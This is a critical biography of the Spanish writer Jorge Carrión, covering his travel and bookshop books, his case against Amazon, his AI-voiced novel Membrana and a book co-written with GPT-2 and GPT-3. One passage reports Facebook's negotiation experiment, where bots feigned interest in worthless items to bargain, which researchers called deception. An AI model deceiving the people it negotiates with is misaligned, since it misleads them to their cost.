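# Jorge Carrión: the Spanish writer and critic who turned to writing with machines

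## Career: novelist, teacher and cultural journalist

Jorge Carrión (Tarragona, 1976) is a Spanish novelist, essayist and critic who teaches creative writing in Barcelona. Readers abroad know him mainly for *Librerías* (*Bookshops*), but since about 2019 he has also written about artificial intelligence, in a podcast, in the novel *Membrana* and in a 2023 book that he made with two language models. A language model is a program that writes by predicting what comes next in a text, having been trained on large amounts of text; *La literatura y la inteligencia artificial* (Herrerías, 2026) similarly describes ChatGPT and Claude as "probabilistic prediction". Because of this work, people now ask him about AI. *Conferencia de Jorge Carrión el miércoles 16 de octubre a las 12.30* (Universidad de Granada, 2024) announced his seminar on the novel as a narrative laboratory of AI. When he visited Ecuador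 for the Guayaquil book fair in September 2026, Jiménez (2026) asked him about the technology's risks and how to live with it, in *Jorge Carrión, en entrevista con EL COMERCIO*.

Carrión took a doctorate in Humanities at Universitat Pompeu Fabra with a thesis on two writers who lived abroad, the Spaniard Juan Goytisolo and the German W. G. Sebald. Iberoamericana/Vervuert published it in 2009 as *Viaje contra espacio* ("Journey against space"). Carrión begins the book by attacking a favourite distinction of travel writers, between the traveller, who moves slowly and belongs nowhere, and the tourist, who hurries home after a few weeks. Those who make the distinction usually cite a page of Paul Bowles's novel *The Sheltering Sky* (1949). Carrión replies that "we are all tourists". He argues that the self-styled travellers drew the distinction themselves, in print, where tourists could not reply,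 and that the slowness Bowles describes costs money.

The comparison of Goytisolo and Sebald fills the middle of the book. Conte Imbert (2011) explains in *Las afinidades espaciales en sus relecturas de la Historia* that a journey "against space", in Carrión's sense, rewrites the map the traveller has inherited. Goytisolo writes against Spain and moves south, to Almería and the Maghreb, while Sebald writes against Germany from England and looks east for the histories of people whom exile and murder had removed from memory. Both keep writing in a mother tongue that a dictatorship had spoiled, and have to reclaim it. Years later, answering students' questions in the Universidad de Ginebra's *Entrevista del 12 de diciembre de 2023 con Jorge Carrión*, Carrión said the thesis had taught him that Sebald has one masterpiece, *Austerlitz*, while Goytisolo, he thinks, has none, or rather his masterpiece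 is everything he wrote taken together. After noticing this, Carrión gradually stopped studying books one at a time.

Carrión also sat on the editorial board of the magazine *Lateral* from 2000 to 2005 and co-directed the literary journal *Quimera* from 2006 to 2009, according to CCCB Lab's *Jorge Carrión*, a biography from Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture. He published several travel books in the same period. Herder's *Jorge Carrión* lists *La brújula* (2006), *GR-83* (2007) and *Australia* (2008), and the author's note to his essay *Bookmarks* (2016) adds *La piel de La Boca* (2008). A later travel book, *Crónica de viaje* (2014), is a collage of fake Google search pages through which Carrión investigates his family's migration from Andalusia to Catalonia, according to the novelist Germán Sierra's *Our Dystopia-mediated Afterlife* (2017).

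Carrión began teaching in 2005 or 2006. He told Martínez González, in *Entre lo clásico y lo viral*, that the poet and translator José María Micó came up with the idea for the university's master's in literary creation and invited him to join it when he was 29. He started as academic coordinator and later became co-director. Biographers disagree about the later title. Barcelona City Council (2020) calls him "co-director", while CCCB Lab uses both "director" and "codirects" on a single page. Azkuna Zentroa's *Carrión, Jorge*, a note from a Bilbao arts centre written in 2022 or later, uses "director". None of these sources dates a change of title, so the safest conclusion is that he was co-director by 2020.

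Micó and Carrión chose not to make the master's an official degree, because that would have limited them to tenured lecturers with doctorates. Carrión points out that Borges, who never finished secondary school, could not have taught on an official master's. *Master in Literary Creation*, UPF Barcelona School of Management's programme page for the course starting in October 2026, lists a length of nine months, a price of €9,000 and a 76 per cent share of international students. Each student finishes with a project of 50 to 75 pages, most of it an unpublished literary text. Carrión told Martínez González that academic life as such does not interest him at all, and that the master's lets him work in a university without writing papers or going to conferences. He also wondered whether people would remember the course in ten or twenty years and forget his books.

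### *Los muertos* and the rights of fictional characters

Carrión published the novel *Los muertos* ("The Dead") in 2010, well before he took up AI. In it he first asks at length what people might owe to beings that are not human. Characters who die in novels, films and television series go on living in New York. Carrión used to say that the whole plan came to him in a hotel in Petra, Jordan, after a day walking around the site, while he was reading *See Under: Love*, David Grossman's novel about the Holocaust. Then he checked his travel notebook and found that it had happened a year later, on another trip. He still tells the Petra version, but warns that it is false.

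The plan has four parts. The first is a season of a television series, the second is a report that makes the reader doubt everything in the first, the third is another season, and the fourth is an essay that casts doubt on all three. The series exists only in the book. In *Leer una serie y ver una novela*, Marcelo Topuzian shows how closely Carrión imitates a television series in prose, with eight chapters per season to match the eight episodes and one scene per paragraph.

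*Los muertos* begins in 1995, when a naked man whom the narrator calls only the New One opens his eyes in a puddle in a blind alley in upper Manhattan. Readers who know *Blade Runner* will eventually recognise him as Gaff, but he does not know this himself. The dead arrive without memories and go to an outlaw psychic for a reading of their past. They cannot look themselves up because their world has no fiction, and its television shows only news and documentaries, as Vanney (2019) notes in *Textualidad mediática y realidad aumentada en Los muertos de Jorge Carrión*. The first season follows their search for others from the same story and the older residents' hostility towards the new arrivals, which Sierra compares with the fear of refugees in Europe and the United States. By the second season, people can find their kin on the internet or invent a past to gain a following, so there are several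 Tony Sopranos. Then the characters begin to vanish, a few at first and finally all of them, in an epidemic that Carrión explicitly likens to the Holocaust.

The two critical texts turn from that world to the audience of the series. In the first, an invented critic named Martha H. De Santis reports that viewers have started to mourn dead characters in earnest, and that many do so on Mypain.com, a social network where users bid at auction to become the avatar of a character they have lost. She writes that critics have long discussed how literature represents real deaths, but never how a character's death can cause collective pain. Two invented scholars, whose names barely disguise those of the real film writers Jordi Balló and Xavier Pérez, sign the closing essay. They go further than De Santis and argue that the people ultimately responsible for all those massacres were "we, spectators",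 who had consumed them as a show.

The book ends with an interview with the supposed creators of the series, George Carrington and Mario Alvares. Topuzian points out that both names distort Carrión's own, and that the pair have more control than any television writer: they write every script, fix the number of seasons by contract and bar the actors from any other screen role. They need this control so that critics will treat the series as a work of art with authors, and Topuzian reads this as a reflection on authorship. In *Teleshakespeare* (2011), his essay on American television, Carrión argues that series deserve the kind of reading that critics give to literature. He jokingly cites his own invented series, *Los muertos*, "for Fox", as the only case of total control by the writers.

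Carrión told students at the University of Geneva that he could not have asked in an essay whether fictional characters have rights, because the question is "too crazy" ("demasiado loca"), and that a novel is the right place for it. He defended the question by arguing that ideas about rights change over time. When he wrote the book, he said, there were already declarations of rights for the higher primates, meant to regulate laboratory experiments. Spanish law now forbids people to abandon a dog and has rules on who keeps the pet in a divorce. Octopuses, elephants and whales have legal protection. If he had asked someone in the 1970s whether an octopus should have rights, that person would have thought him mad. He made the same point with smoking in university classrooms, and with the word "genocide", which a lawyer had to invent before a court could try anyone for it.

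Carrión answers only one objection, that the idea sounds absurd, by showing that sensible laws once sounded absurd too. But he draws his examples from proposals that were eventually accepted, and many others still seem absurd. His comparison with animals also fails in the most important respect, because the usual reason for protecting an octopus is that it can suffer, whereas Gaff cannot suffer.

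I think his other examples in Geneva are more convincing for readers who share that doubt. His friend the novelist Andrés Neuman considers it illegitimate to kill a child in a novel merely as a narrative device, and Carrión does not want his own sons to kill people in video games. Neither man has to believe that the victim feels anything, because both are worried about the conduct of the person who writes, reads or plays. The invented scholars in *Los muertos* similarly blame the spectators.

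The novel won a prize at the Chambéry festival in France, and Carrión built a cycle around it, *Las huellas* ("The Footprints"). In *Los huérfanos* ("The Orphans", 2014), the debates that the television series started grow so radical that they lead to a third world war. Goytisolo, the subject of the thesis, praised that book in the newspaper *El País*. *Los turistas* ("The Tourists", 2015) completes the trilogy, though Herder notes that it also stands on its own. The French publisher Seuil bought the rights to all three. Sierra counts four books because he includes *Los difuntos* ("The Deceased", 2015), a short steampunk prequel set in an imaginary nineteenth-century New York.

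### The classic and the viral

Carrión has written for newspapers throughout his career. According to CCCB Lab, he has spent more than fifteen years at "Cultura/s", the culture supplement of the Barcelona daily *La Vanguardia*. The Creative Independent's *Jorge Carrion* also lists *The New York Times en Español* among the papers he has written for. *El valor de la memoria en el mercado de la atención* (González Tornero, 2024) counted 165 pieces by him in *La Vanguardia* between 2019 and 2023 and studied eighteen about reading.

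Carrión's columns are quick responses to the week's events, and some are better argued than others. In "¿Para qué sirve leer?" ("What is reading for?", 23 March 2020), from the first days of Spain's lockdown, he wrote that people were staying at home, and could tell hoaxes from facts, because they had read. He did not compare them with people who had not read, and he counted even shoppers who no longer read as evidence because they once had. He argued more carefully in a piece for *The New York Times* (25 October 2020) that the setting of an experience, different every time, fixes it in memory, which is why meeting in person is better than meeting on a screen and why many people still prefer paper books. In "El canon algorítmico" ("The algorithmic canon", 14 July 2021), he turned to the algorithms that decide which digital creators an audience sees. He ended hopefully, arguing that what we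 call artificial intelligence is also human intelligence because people wrote the code.

Carrión tries to cover what he calls "the classic and the viral" ("lo clásico y lo viral"). He told the Geneva students that most people read Shakespeare and watch *The Simpsons* without any trouble, and that cultural journalists should represent culture as people live it, memes included. He said that making something go viral is very hard and takes craft. His examples were the Argentine producer Bizarrap, who can bring Shakira to an audience of fifteen-year-olds, and Taylor Swift, whose following he compared to a religion. He also said that he has very few readers in weeks when he writes about comics or contemporary art, and many when he writes about television series or ChatGPT. He considers it his duty to balance his own tastes against the general interest.

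This position is slightly at odds with Carrión's column of 12 January 2022, "Que se joda el lector medio" ("Screw the average reader"). He complained there that publishers underestimate the public, that writers must now be extremely kind to the average reader to succeed in the market, and that experimental work therefore lacks support. The two positions are compatible if readers drawn by ChatGPT go on to read more difficult work. Carrión plainly hopes they will, though his own account of the weeks with few readers gives him little reason to.

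He also moves from criticism to production. In the Geneva interview he said that a long-time reader of a form at some point starts to make it, and that this had happened to him with comics about ten years earlier, with podcasts about five years earlier, and now with television. His first work for the screen, the documentary series *Booklovers*, had just premiered in 2023, after he had spent some fifteen years writing about other people's series. He had told Martínez González that only someone who has studied a language for a long time, to the point of erudition, can add anything to it. His moves into comics and television fit this strict rule well enough, but his move into podcasts does not, since by his own account he had been listening to them for only three years.

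## From bookshops to algorithms and AI narrators

Carrión wrote *Librerías* in 2012, and Anagrama published it in 2013 as a finalist for its essay prize. It is a history of bookshops by someone who has travelled to see them. A Catalan notice from the Universitat de Barcelona, *Allà on la literatura es torna més física*, places it among books that try to preserve the memory of a fading world. Carrión sounded more hopeful when Claudia Cavallín interviewed him in Altaïr, a travel bookshop in Barcelona, apparently in 2018. He told her that the war might be lost, but people would go on loving physical books for years.

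Cavallín asked whether bookshops were "non-places", the anthropologist Marc Augé's term for airports, shopping centres and other spaces where people can stay anonymous. Carrión half agreed, because bookshops everywhere have shelves on a human scale and arrange their stock by subject, novelty or alphabet, so a stranger immediately feels at home. But each shop has its own history and identity. Altaïr had been a meeting point for travellers for decades, and it still had brown wooden shelves when most of its neighbours had switched to Ikea.

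The arrangement matters to him because a reader can see it. A customer can take in a table of new titles at a glance, and Carrión thinks nobody has yet found a way to make that possible on a screen. He compared the table to a clock dial, which shows the present hour among all the others, and the screen to a digital display, which shows only the present hour. Amazon's website reminded him of Borges's story "The Library of Babel", about a library that holds every possible book, most of them gibberish. The clock comparison slightly overstates what the table shows, since a customer can't see which books the bookseller decided not to stock.

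Carrión admitted to Cavallín that he could not have written *Librerías* without Google. He had built the book like a network, with many nodes and no centre. He also told her that we are moving from anthropocentrism to "codigocentrismo", a world centred on code. The remark is an early sign of where his interests were going.

### The case against Amazon

"Contra Amazon. Siete razones / un manifiesto" ("Against Amazon: seven reasons / a manifesto") first appeared online in the magazine *Jot Down* in April 2017. The English translation followed in November, on a website and as a hand-sewn booklet. The Canadian publisher Biblioasis meant the booklet for about 300 booksellers and journalists but gave away almost 3,000 copies. That success led to a book of essays, *Contra Amazon*, which opens with the manifesto and was published by Galaxia Gutenberg in September 2019 (Carrión, 2019).

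Carrión begins with a building that was the head office of the Barcelona publisher Gustavo Gili for 55 years and that Amazon was using for its local operations by 2017. He calls this "symbolic expropriation", and he thinks the company's founder, Jeff Bezos, did the same to books. Bezos chose them because no shop could stock every title, took a course with the American booksellers' association, and quickly acquired the prestige that books had built up over centuries. Amazon then sold everything else under cover of that prestige. Carrión insists that Amazon is a hypermarket, not a bookshop.

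His second reason is that Amazon's warehouses require people to work like robots. He writes that we are all cyborgs because we depend on our phones, but that we do not want to be robots. He recalls a contest in which Amazon had machines pick up a rubber duck, a bag of Oreos, a toy dog and a book as fast as they could, and the company treated the four as equivalent goods.

The third is hypocrisy. Barcelona's Europa bookshop, which a neo-Nazi ran for 24 years, closed after charges that included incitement to hatred, while Amazon went on selling books that deny the Holocaust and said it did not believe in censorship. Yet during Amazon's dispute with the publisher Hachette, the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin complained that customers had trouble finding her books on the site. Carrión blames Amazon both for what it sells and for what it hides, which seems contradictory unless his real objection is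 that Amazon selects books while pretending not to.

He develops that thought in the fourth reason, which opposes what he calls a new empire. Amazon has no booksellers, and an algorithm recommends books based on what other customers bought. Carrión argues that there is still an intermediary between the reader and the book, though the process is so quick that there seems not to be, and that the customer gives up money and data for it. The fifth reason is surveillance. A Kindle records which page a reader gives up on, how fast they read and what they underline. Carrión therefore sees "permanent disconnection" as the great advantage of a printed book, more than its durability or its help to memory.

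In the sixth he defends delay, arguing that desire stops being desire if we satisfy it at once. He thinks it is good to go to the shop, fail to find the book, order it and wait a day or three. He also wants booksellers to copy Amazon's jumble, with Argentine wine beside the complete works of Borges, as long as they give the mixture a meaning. In the seventh he says he is not naive and admits that he watches Amazon's series, searches on Google and gives his data to Facebook. He asks only for a "minimal and necessary" resistance.

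Readers who live far from a good bookshop can fairly object that Amazon offers them more books at lower prices. Carrión raises parts of this objection himself, and he more or less concedes the point about range. He buys books he cannot find elsewhere through IberLibro, whose parent company Amazon bought in 2008, and his rule of using independent shops covers only books in print. *Against Amazon*, the English text published by Literary Hub, keeps this admission in full. He answers the point about price by saying that cheap books turn out expensive because buyers also give up their data. That is true but incomplete, since a reader with little money may sensibly prefer giving up data to paying more.

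His answer on access is the weakest. Waiting 72 hours is a pleasure for a man who can walk to Nollegiu, his neighbourhood bookshop, and read there over a coffee, but it offers little to someone whose town has no bookshop. Writers have an access problem too, and National Book Critics Circle's *Everything and Less*, a review of Mark McGurl's study of the novel in the age of Amazon, mentions how easy the company has made it to publish a book. Carrión counts that ease as a loss because it removes the last human being from the process. A better reply would have been the point he made to Cavallín, that anyone in Barcelona could join the public libraries for one euro and borrow up to eighteen items at a time, though that helps only in cities that pay for such libraries.

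### Work, content and platforms

In the manifesto, Carrión defended one kind of shop against another. Over the next few years he came to treat both as platforms, by which he means structures that gather works and determine how people encounter them. He told students at the University of Geneva that bookshops and libraries are platforms in the classic sense, while Netflix, Amazon and YouTube are platforms in the viral sense.

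His example was a search for "Tarantino". If a library has no films by Tarantino, its catalogue returns nothing. Netflix would still return a hundred films, including one in which he appears as a character, one he influenced, and one that the algorithm predicts someone searching for him might like. Carrión uses this example to distinguish a work ("obra"), which an author made and finished, from content ("contenido"), which a platform can exchange for something similar. He defends the work but concedes that most cultural objects now in circulation are content.

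The example is good because the reader learns from the empty result that the thing exists and is missing here, whereas the hundred substitutes hide the gap. But Carrión compares a library's catalogue with Netflix's recommendations, and a librarian or a bookshop would also suggest something else. In his own account of an ideal bookshop visit, the customer goes in for one book, leafs through it, abandons it and begins to desire another, so substitution is part of the pleasure. But the bookshop customer, unlike the Netflix viewer, knows that the second book is not the one they came for.

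In *Lo viral* (2020), Carrión applies this interest in circulation to the pandemic and returns to his pairing of the classic and the viral. Revista de la Universidad de México (2021) describes the book as a "fake" diary. He told *La Marea* in November 2020 that digitisation was moving much faster than the human brain could assimilate. Three years earlier, he had welcomed the same gap in the manifesto, writing that buildings change quickly but minds, fortunately, do not.

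By then he had also begun to write about minds other than human ones. Rodríguez-Ruiz and Rodríguez-García (2022), in *Literaturas posthumanas*, summarise a 2019 essay in which Carrión argues that it is time to accept that animals, plants and artificial systems can think and feel. He believes we have failed to see this because we cannot imagine an intelligence without translating it into human terms. The cyborg of the manifesto reappears as a "cyborg alliance" between people and technology, without which, he argues, we can no longer advance. He adds that evolution obliges us to imagine machines that will surpass us intellectually, and that this prospect has helped us recognise the intelligences we are tied to by biology.

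This is plausible as history. People who argue about whether a machine can think have to decide what thinking is, and may then reconsider whether an animal such as an octopus thinks. The claim is much weaker as an argument about feeling, because Carrión groups together beings that resemble us in very different ways. Animals share an evolutionary history with us, and many have a nervous system, whereas a program may learn without feeling anything. He blurred the same distinction in Geneva in 2023, when he compared fictional characters with animals.

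### Three ways of giving AI a voice

Carrión next wrote fiction in which such intelligences speak. In *Una membrana creativa*, Pastor (2025) reads several of Carrión's works as a single project of conceptual writing, which Pastor calls the "cycle of the 21st century". The cycle consists of *Lo viral*, the podcast *Solaris*, the novels *Membrana* and *Todos los museos son novelas de ciencia ficción*, and Carrión's essays for *The New York Times*. These works share themes and date from a short period, 2019 to 2022.

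*Solaris* (2020–2021) is a series of "sound essays" that, in Carrión's words, examine parts of reality likely to be "the vanguard of the future". It won an Ondas, one of Spain's main broadcasting prizes, according to Telos' *Las lecturas sobre inteligencia artificial de Jorge Carrión*. One of its voices is an artificial intelligence called Ella ("She"). During the podcast, Ella becomes Vosotres, a plural "you" with the gender-neutral ending that some Spanish speakers use, and begins to speak in the plural. Carrión told the Geneva students that he made this change because he thinks an artificial intelligence is a network with no gender, never a single subject. This is hard to express in Spanish, which marks gender in so many words.

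*Membrana* ("Membrane") won the Ciudad de Barbastro novel prize in June 2021 and came out that October. The novel takes the form of a catalogue for a Museum of the 21st Century, set after that century has ended. Its narrators are artificial intelligences who call themselves "nosotras", a feminine "we". In a review also titled *Membrana*, the novelist José Ovejero warns that summarizing the plot and characters would be at odds with the book. Each chapter opens with exhibit labels. The first room has the remains of a Neanderthal fire from Gibraltar, a spindle, a Chinese mural, the skeleton of a giant extinct marsupial and an early Singer sewing machine.

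The narrators construct a family tree from these objects. Their grandmothers are all the women who ever wove, beginning with Arachne, whom Athena turned into a spider for weaving too well. In front of Velázquez's painting *The Spinners*, they observe that human critics kept looking for its subject in the mythological scene at the back, while they themselves always knew that the women at the spinning wheel were the protagonists. They are even more interested in Disney's *Pinocchio*, in which the fairy gives the wooden boy Jiminy Cricket because he has no conscience. They call the cricket his "personal assistant" and "external morality", and recall that in Carlo Collodi's original the puppet squashes the cricket with a hammer. Carrión (2021), in *Membrana*, is at his best in passages like this one, where a machine makes a familiar story look different by claiming it as an ancestor.

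The narrators have also exterminated humanity, which Carrión says he did not know when he started writing. He began with a voice, a museum and the idea of a catalogue, and thought the narrators had only made museums. He told the students that they "really turn bad on page 80".

The first pages do not quite fit this account. In the third sentence, the narrators already mention "the liberation", "the goodbye" and "the true after", and they soon remark that human history was always a catastrophe. Carrión says that he edited and expanded the book later, so he may have added these hints once he knew the ending, or he may have written the phrases first and worked out their meaning afterwards. Some caution about the account is reasonable in any case, given the false Petra story he tells about *Los muertos*.

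The Geneva students asked whether a murderous feminine "we" repeats an old distrust of women. Carrión called the criticism legitimate and said any such meaning was unconscious. He said he chose the feminine because "inteligencia artificial" is feminine in Spanish, and that the voice then led him to daughters, mothers, grandmothers and stepmothers. He pointed out that the English translation loses the gender. Grammar explains the pronoun well enough but not the stepmothers, and his preference for the neutral "elles" suggests he saw the difficulty.

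A dissertation, *Un posible lenguaje de la inteligencia artificial en "Membrana" de Jorge Carrión* (2025), studies the narrators' speech as a possible language for AI and an alternative to a human-centred account of history. The narrators use an ornate literary Spanish, full of lists, inversions and colons, and repeat the refrain "nosotras nos entendemos" ("we understand each other"). This is an ordinary idiom meaning roughly "we know what we mean", but here it also excludes the reader, because the speakers are machines that have outlived everyone else.

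Carrión then had the chance to build the museum itself when the Centro José Guerrero in Granada agreed to an exhibition based on *Membrana*. He wrote a spin-off about himself for it, though Veredes observes that the natural step would have been to fill the rooms according to the existing catalogue. For three months from late 2021, the pages of the new novel covered the walls in type of different sizes, with a red thread to mark the route and a recording of Carrión reading aloud.

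The book of the exhibition, *Todos los museos son novelas de ciencia ficción* ("All museums are science fiction novels", 2022), is both a novel and a catalogue. In June 2019 a character named Jorge Carrión receives an email from Mare, who seems to live in the future. They correspond for several maddening weeks, according to Museo Thyssen's *All museums are science fiction novels*, while he consults artists, Google and experts in quantum physics, cybersecurity and AI to understand what is happening to him. Mare is an algorithm. Carrión told the Geneva students that he took the name from a word for "mother" and liked its final "e", again a neutral ending. Unlike the visitor addressed by the machines in *Membrana*, who cannot answer, the character can ask questions and look for expert help.

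### Bob and Alice

One episode in *Membrana*, in which two AI systems called Bob and Alice develop their own language, is based on a real event. When Jiménez asked about it in September 2026, Carrión replied that it had already happened years earlier, and that anyone can now tell ChatGPT or Claude to invent a language. He was thinking of a Facebook experiment, which *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail.

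The researchers wanted programs that could bargain in English. They first paid pairs of people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to divide a handful of books, hats and balls between them. Each person had private values for the items, adding up to ten points, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. This produced 5,808 conversations. A neural network trained to imitate them wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

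So the researchers added reinforcement learning, in which a program practises and adjusts its behaviour according to a score. Two copies of the model negotiated with each other. After each conversation, the procedure compared a copy's score with the running average and made the words it had used more likely if the score was above average, and less likely if it was below. This adjustment takes no account of whether the words are good English, so if both copies are learning, they can adapt to each other's odd phrasing without being corrected. *Deal or No Deal?* reports that updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". Slides by Lewis, the lead author, show one program repeating "to me" over and over after the words "balls have zero".

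Lewis and colleagues corrected this in two ways. They trained only one copy and kept the other fixed as it was after learning from human conversations. After every four rounds of reinforcement, they also trained the learning copy on human examples for one round. The resulting model could bargain with people, although its English was still slightly less like theirs than that of a model trained only to imitate people.

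Newspapers gave a different account that summer. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected the headlines, including one in *The Sun* that asked whether machines were taking over, and replied that these were two "dumb bots". Georgia Tech's *Facebook AI Researcher Slams 'Irresponsible' Reports About Smart Bot Experiment* (2017) reports that Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper, was annoyed by the coverage. In WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017), Batra explained that the team had forgotten to reward the bots for speaking as people do. Facebook did not shut them down in alarm. Sneha (2017), in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own*, found that the team had reprogrammed them to use English, and Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017)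 quotes the reason, which was that the researchers wanted bots that could talk to people.

Carrión's version, at least as Jiménez reports it, is therefore closer to the headlines than to the experiment. Lewis and colleagues did not test whether the repeated words carried information from one program to the other, which someone would have to show before calling the output a language. A novelist may still use the legend, and Carrión's general idea has some support, since the same paper cites two other studies from 2017 in which researchers did get programs to invent languages.

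Lewis and colleagues also reported behaviour that would have suited *Membrana* better. Some of their models showed interest in an item that was worth nothing to them, then "compromised" by giving it up. In one conversation, only the two hats had value for the program. It first asked for everything except the ball, was refused, then asked for just the hats and let the person keep the rest. It scored ten out of ten and the person scored six. The researchers call this deception and say that nobody designed it, but they don't count such cases, and it is hard to tell whether an opening demand for nearly everything is a bluff. The program negotiated in clear English, like the narrators of *Membrana*, who chat about Pinocchio and Velázquez for some eighty pages before the reader learns what they have done.

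## How a book was written with GPT-2 and GPT-3

Carrión wrote every line of the machine narrators in *Membrana* himself. For *Los campos electromagnéticos* ("The Electromagnetic Fields"), published by the Argentine publisher Caja Negra in 2023, he had GPT-2 and GPT-3 produce the central parts and wrote an introduction and an epilogue. The two language models are credited alongside Carrión and the Barcelona collective Taller Estampa. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and GPT-3 has 175 billion, according to Cescut (2023), in *Los campos electromagnéticos*, a review of the book. Both models were superseded long ago. Several reviewers mistakenly call them ChatGPT.

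In a description reprinted in Bookish's *Los campos electromagnéticos*, the publisher presents the book as the first collaboration in Spanish between people and machines. That claim is doubtful as worded, because in 2017 the Mexican researcher Rafael Pérez y Pérez published *Mexica: 20 años, 20 historias*, a collection of stories by a program that follows explicit rules. The book may still be the first in Spanish made with GPT models.

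### From automatic to automated writing

The title adapts *Les Champs magnétiques* ("The Magnetic Fields"), which André Breton and Philippe Soupault wrote in the spring of 1919 and published in 1920. They were 23 and 22. They gave themselves two weeks to a month, sat facing each other at a table and wrote for up to ten hours a day, fast and without corrections. This method, automatic writing, became a central practice of surrealism. Julio Monteverde explains their rules in his introduction to the Spanish edition, *Los campos magnéticos* (2021). Soupault put a random title at the top of each blank page. They wrote some passages as dialogue, and they varied their speed, from the pace of an ordinary letter to a feverish speed that could empty the mind.

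Breton then edited this founding work of automatic writing. He put the pieces in order, made a clean copy and delivered it to the publisher. One chapter, added at the proof stage, is a collage of fragments the pair had already published in magazines.

The method came partly from spiritualist mediums, who emptied their minds and waited for the pen to move. Breton and Soupault copied the procedure but did not believe in a spirit world. They held that everything on the page came from inside the writer.

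In *La escritura artificial*, an extract from his introduction, Carrión (2023) argues that literature is changing much as it did a century ago, when it passed from conscious to unconscious writing. It is now passing to "escritura automatizada" (automated writing), the output of systems that learn from data. The surrealists turned part of their own psyche into literature, while Carrión wants to invite our "exocerebros" (external brains) to tell stories with us, or even without us.

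The comparison fits the procedure well but the source of the words poorly. A language model draws on what other people have written. Carrión reports that GPT-3 learned from Common Crawl, a collection of web text that came to 45 terabytes compressed and 570 gigabytes after filtering. That puts him closer to the medium than to Breton, because the voice comes from outside him. He seems happy with the role. García Recoaro (2024), in *Los campos electromagnéticos*, quotes him telling the magazine *Ñ* that the book uses him as a medium.

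His introduction also contains a more exact precedent, though he uses it for another purpose. In 1894 the Swedish playwright August Strindberg laid photographic paper under the night sky, without a camera or lens, to capture the stars' light directly. The results look like constellations, but the specks are dust, polluted air and chemical reactions. GPT-3's prose similarly looks surrealist although no unconscious mind produced it. Carrión chose Breton and Soupault partly because GPT-3's prose resembles surrealist writing. He told the students at the Universidad de Ginebra that algorithms currently write "in a very surrealist way".

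### Titles as prompts

Taller Estampa proposed the experiment. EINA's *Collective Estampa* describes the group as programmers, filmmakers and researchers who have worked on the uses and ideologies of AI since 2017, beginning with the project *The Bad Pupil*. Grande Rosales (2025), in *Los campos electromagnéticos*, dates the work with Carrión to about 2021, before the public could use such systems freely. Carrión had already accepted when he came across Monteverde's new translation, published for the centenary, and it gave the project its model.

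For the first of the two machine-written parts, Carrión and Estampa used Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3 then available. They gave it altered versions of the surrealists' titles as prompts. "The Mirror without Silvering" became "The Pixel Mirror", and "The Masks and the Coloured Heat" became "The Masks of the Avatars". Other prompts mentioned hackers, Google Earth, quantum computing and Twitter. They also asked the model questions, some of them several times.

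A title at the top of an empty page is a kind of prompt, so the method is closer to Soupault's than it first appears. Unlike Soupault's random titles, however, Carrión's all relate to technology. The people who set the prompts supplied the theme when GPT-3 wrote that artificial intelligence is "a blind god" and we are its blind worshippers.

Sometimes the model replied in English, which Carrión calls "that colonial logic". He and Estampa put those replies through Google Translate, and he edited the Spanish. He left some English words in place. "The Pixel Mirror" contains the sentence "Solo el mirror" ("Only the mirror"), and elsewhere the model wrote that it thinks "out of the box". Yagmour Figuera (2023), in *Escrituras no-creativas de la IA*, quotes Carrión as saying he kept these words because they show how the system translates in order to communicate with us. This is slightly misleading,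 because GPT-3 can continue a text in any language it has learned without first composing it in English. The only translation that certainly took place was the one done with Google Translate. Readers can't tell which of the two programs left "mirror" in the text.

GPT-3 gave different answers when asked repeatedly which was the first book written by an AI. One answer was *El código del diablo* by the "cyberpunk novelist" Carolyn Meinel, though Yagmour Figuera points out that Meinel writes about hacking and is not a novelist. Another was *The Little Prince*. A third was *The Life 3.0 Code*, supposedly from 2019, which looks like a garbled version of Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017). The fourth answer was that nobody knew for certain, but that the estimated date was 2025.

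Most of these texts are also written in a human voice. When asked how it began to write, the model wrote that it had started at school, in language class, "like everyone". Yagmour Figuera thinks the system is built to give humanlike replies and hide that it is artificial. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3 continues a text in a likely way, and in most interviews with writers the person answering went to school. This also explains the reply García Recoaro quotes to Philip K. Dick's question about androids and electric sheep. The model wrote that "we androids" dream of them all the time, because the question suggested an android as the speaker.

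### Jorge Carrión Espejo

The other machine-written part is an essay signed by Jorge Carrión Espejo ("Mirror Jorge Carrión"), a GPT-2 model that Estampa trained to write like Carrión. The essay reworks Carrión's introduction, "Theories and practices of artificial writing", and is titled "An artificial writing of the practices and the theories".

Estampa trained the model on three sets of text. The first was a large quantity of published Spanish, from which it learned the language. The second was a library chosen by Carrión, which included classics, general books on technology and contemporary culture, and books that had mattered to his education, some of them by friends. The third was his own articles, essays and novels. In an interview with Marcuzzi (2023), Carrión said that this final refinement matters more than the base, and that the model therefore writes "a bit" like him.

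The book prints the settings: temperature 1.0, repetition penalty 2.0, top-p 1.0, top-k 50, sampling on, two beams. They control how the program picks each word, or more exactly each token, since GPT-2 works with whole words and fragments of words. At every step the model gives a score to each of about 50,000 tokens. The program turns the scores into probabilities with this formula:

p(i) = exp(x(i) / (T × r(i))) / the sum of exp(x(j) / (T × r(j))) over all candidates j

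Here x is the score, T is the temperature and r is the repetition penalty, which equals 2 for a token that has already appeared and 1 for any other. Suppose there are only three candidates, with scores of 4, 3 and 1.

| Candidate | Score | Probability if none has appeared | Score if A has appeared | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.24 |
| B | 3 | 0.26 | 3 | 0.67 |
| C | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.09 |

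Before the penalty, A is the obvious choice. Once A has appeared, the penalty halves its score, and B becomes almost three times as likely. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the scores unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 would double the differences between them, and A would start with a probability of 0.88.

The remaining settings matter less. Top-k 50 keeps only the fifty likeliest candidates. Top-p can shorten the list further by keeping only the likeliest candidates up to a chosen total probability, but at 1.0 it removes nothing. With sampling on, the program draws at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different texts. With two beams, it develops two continuations in parallel and keeps the one it scores as likelier.

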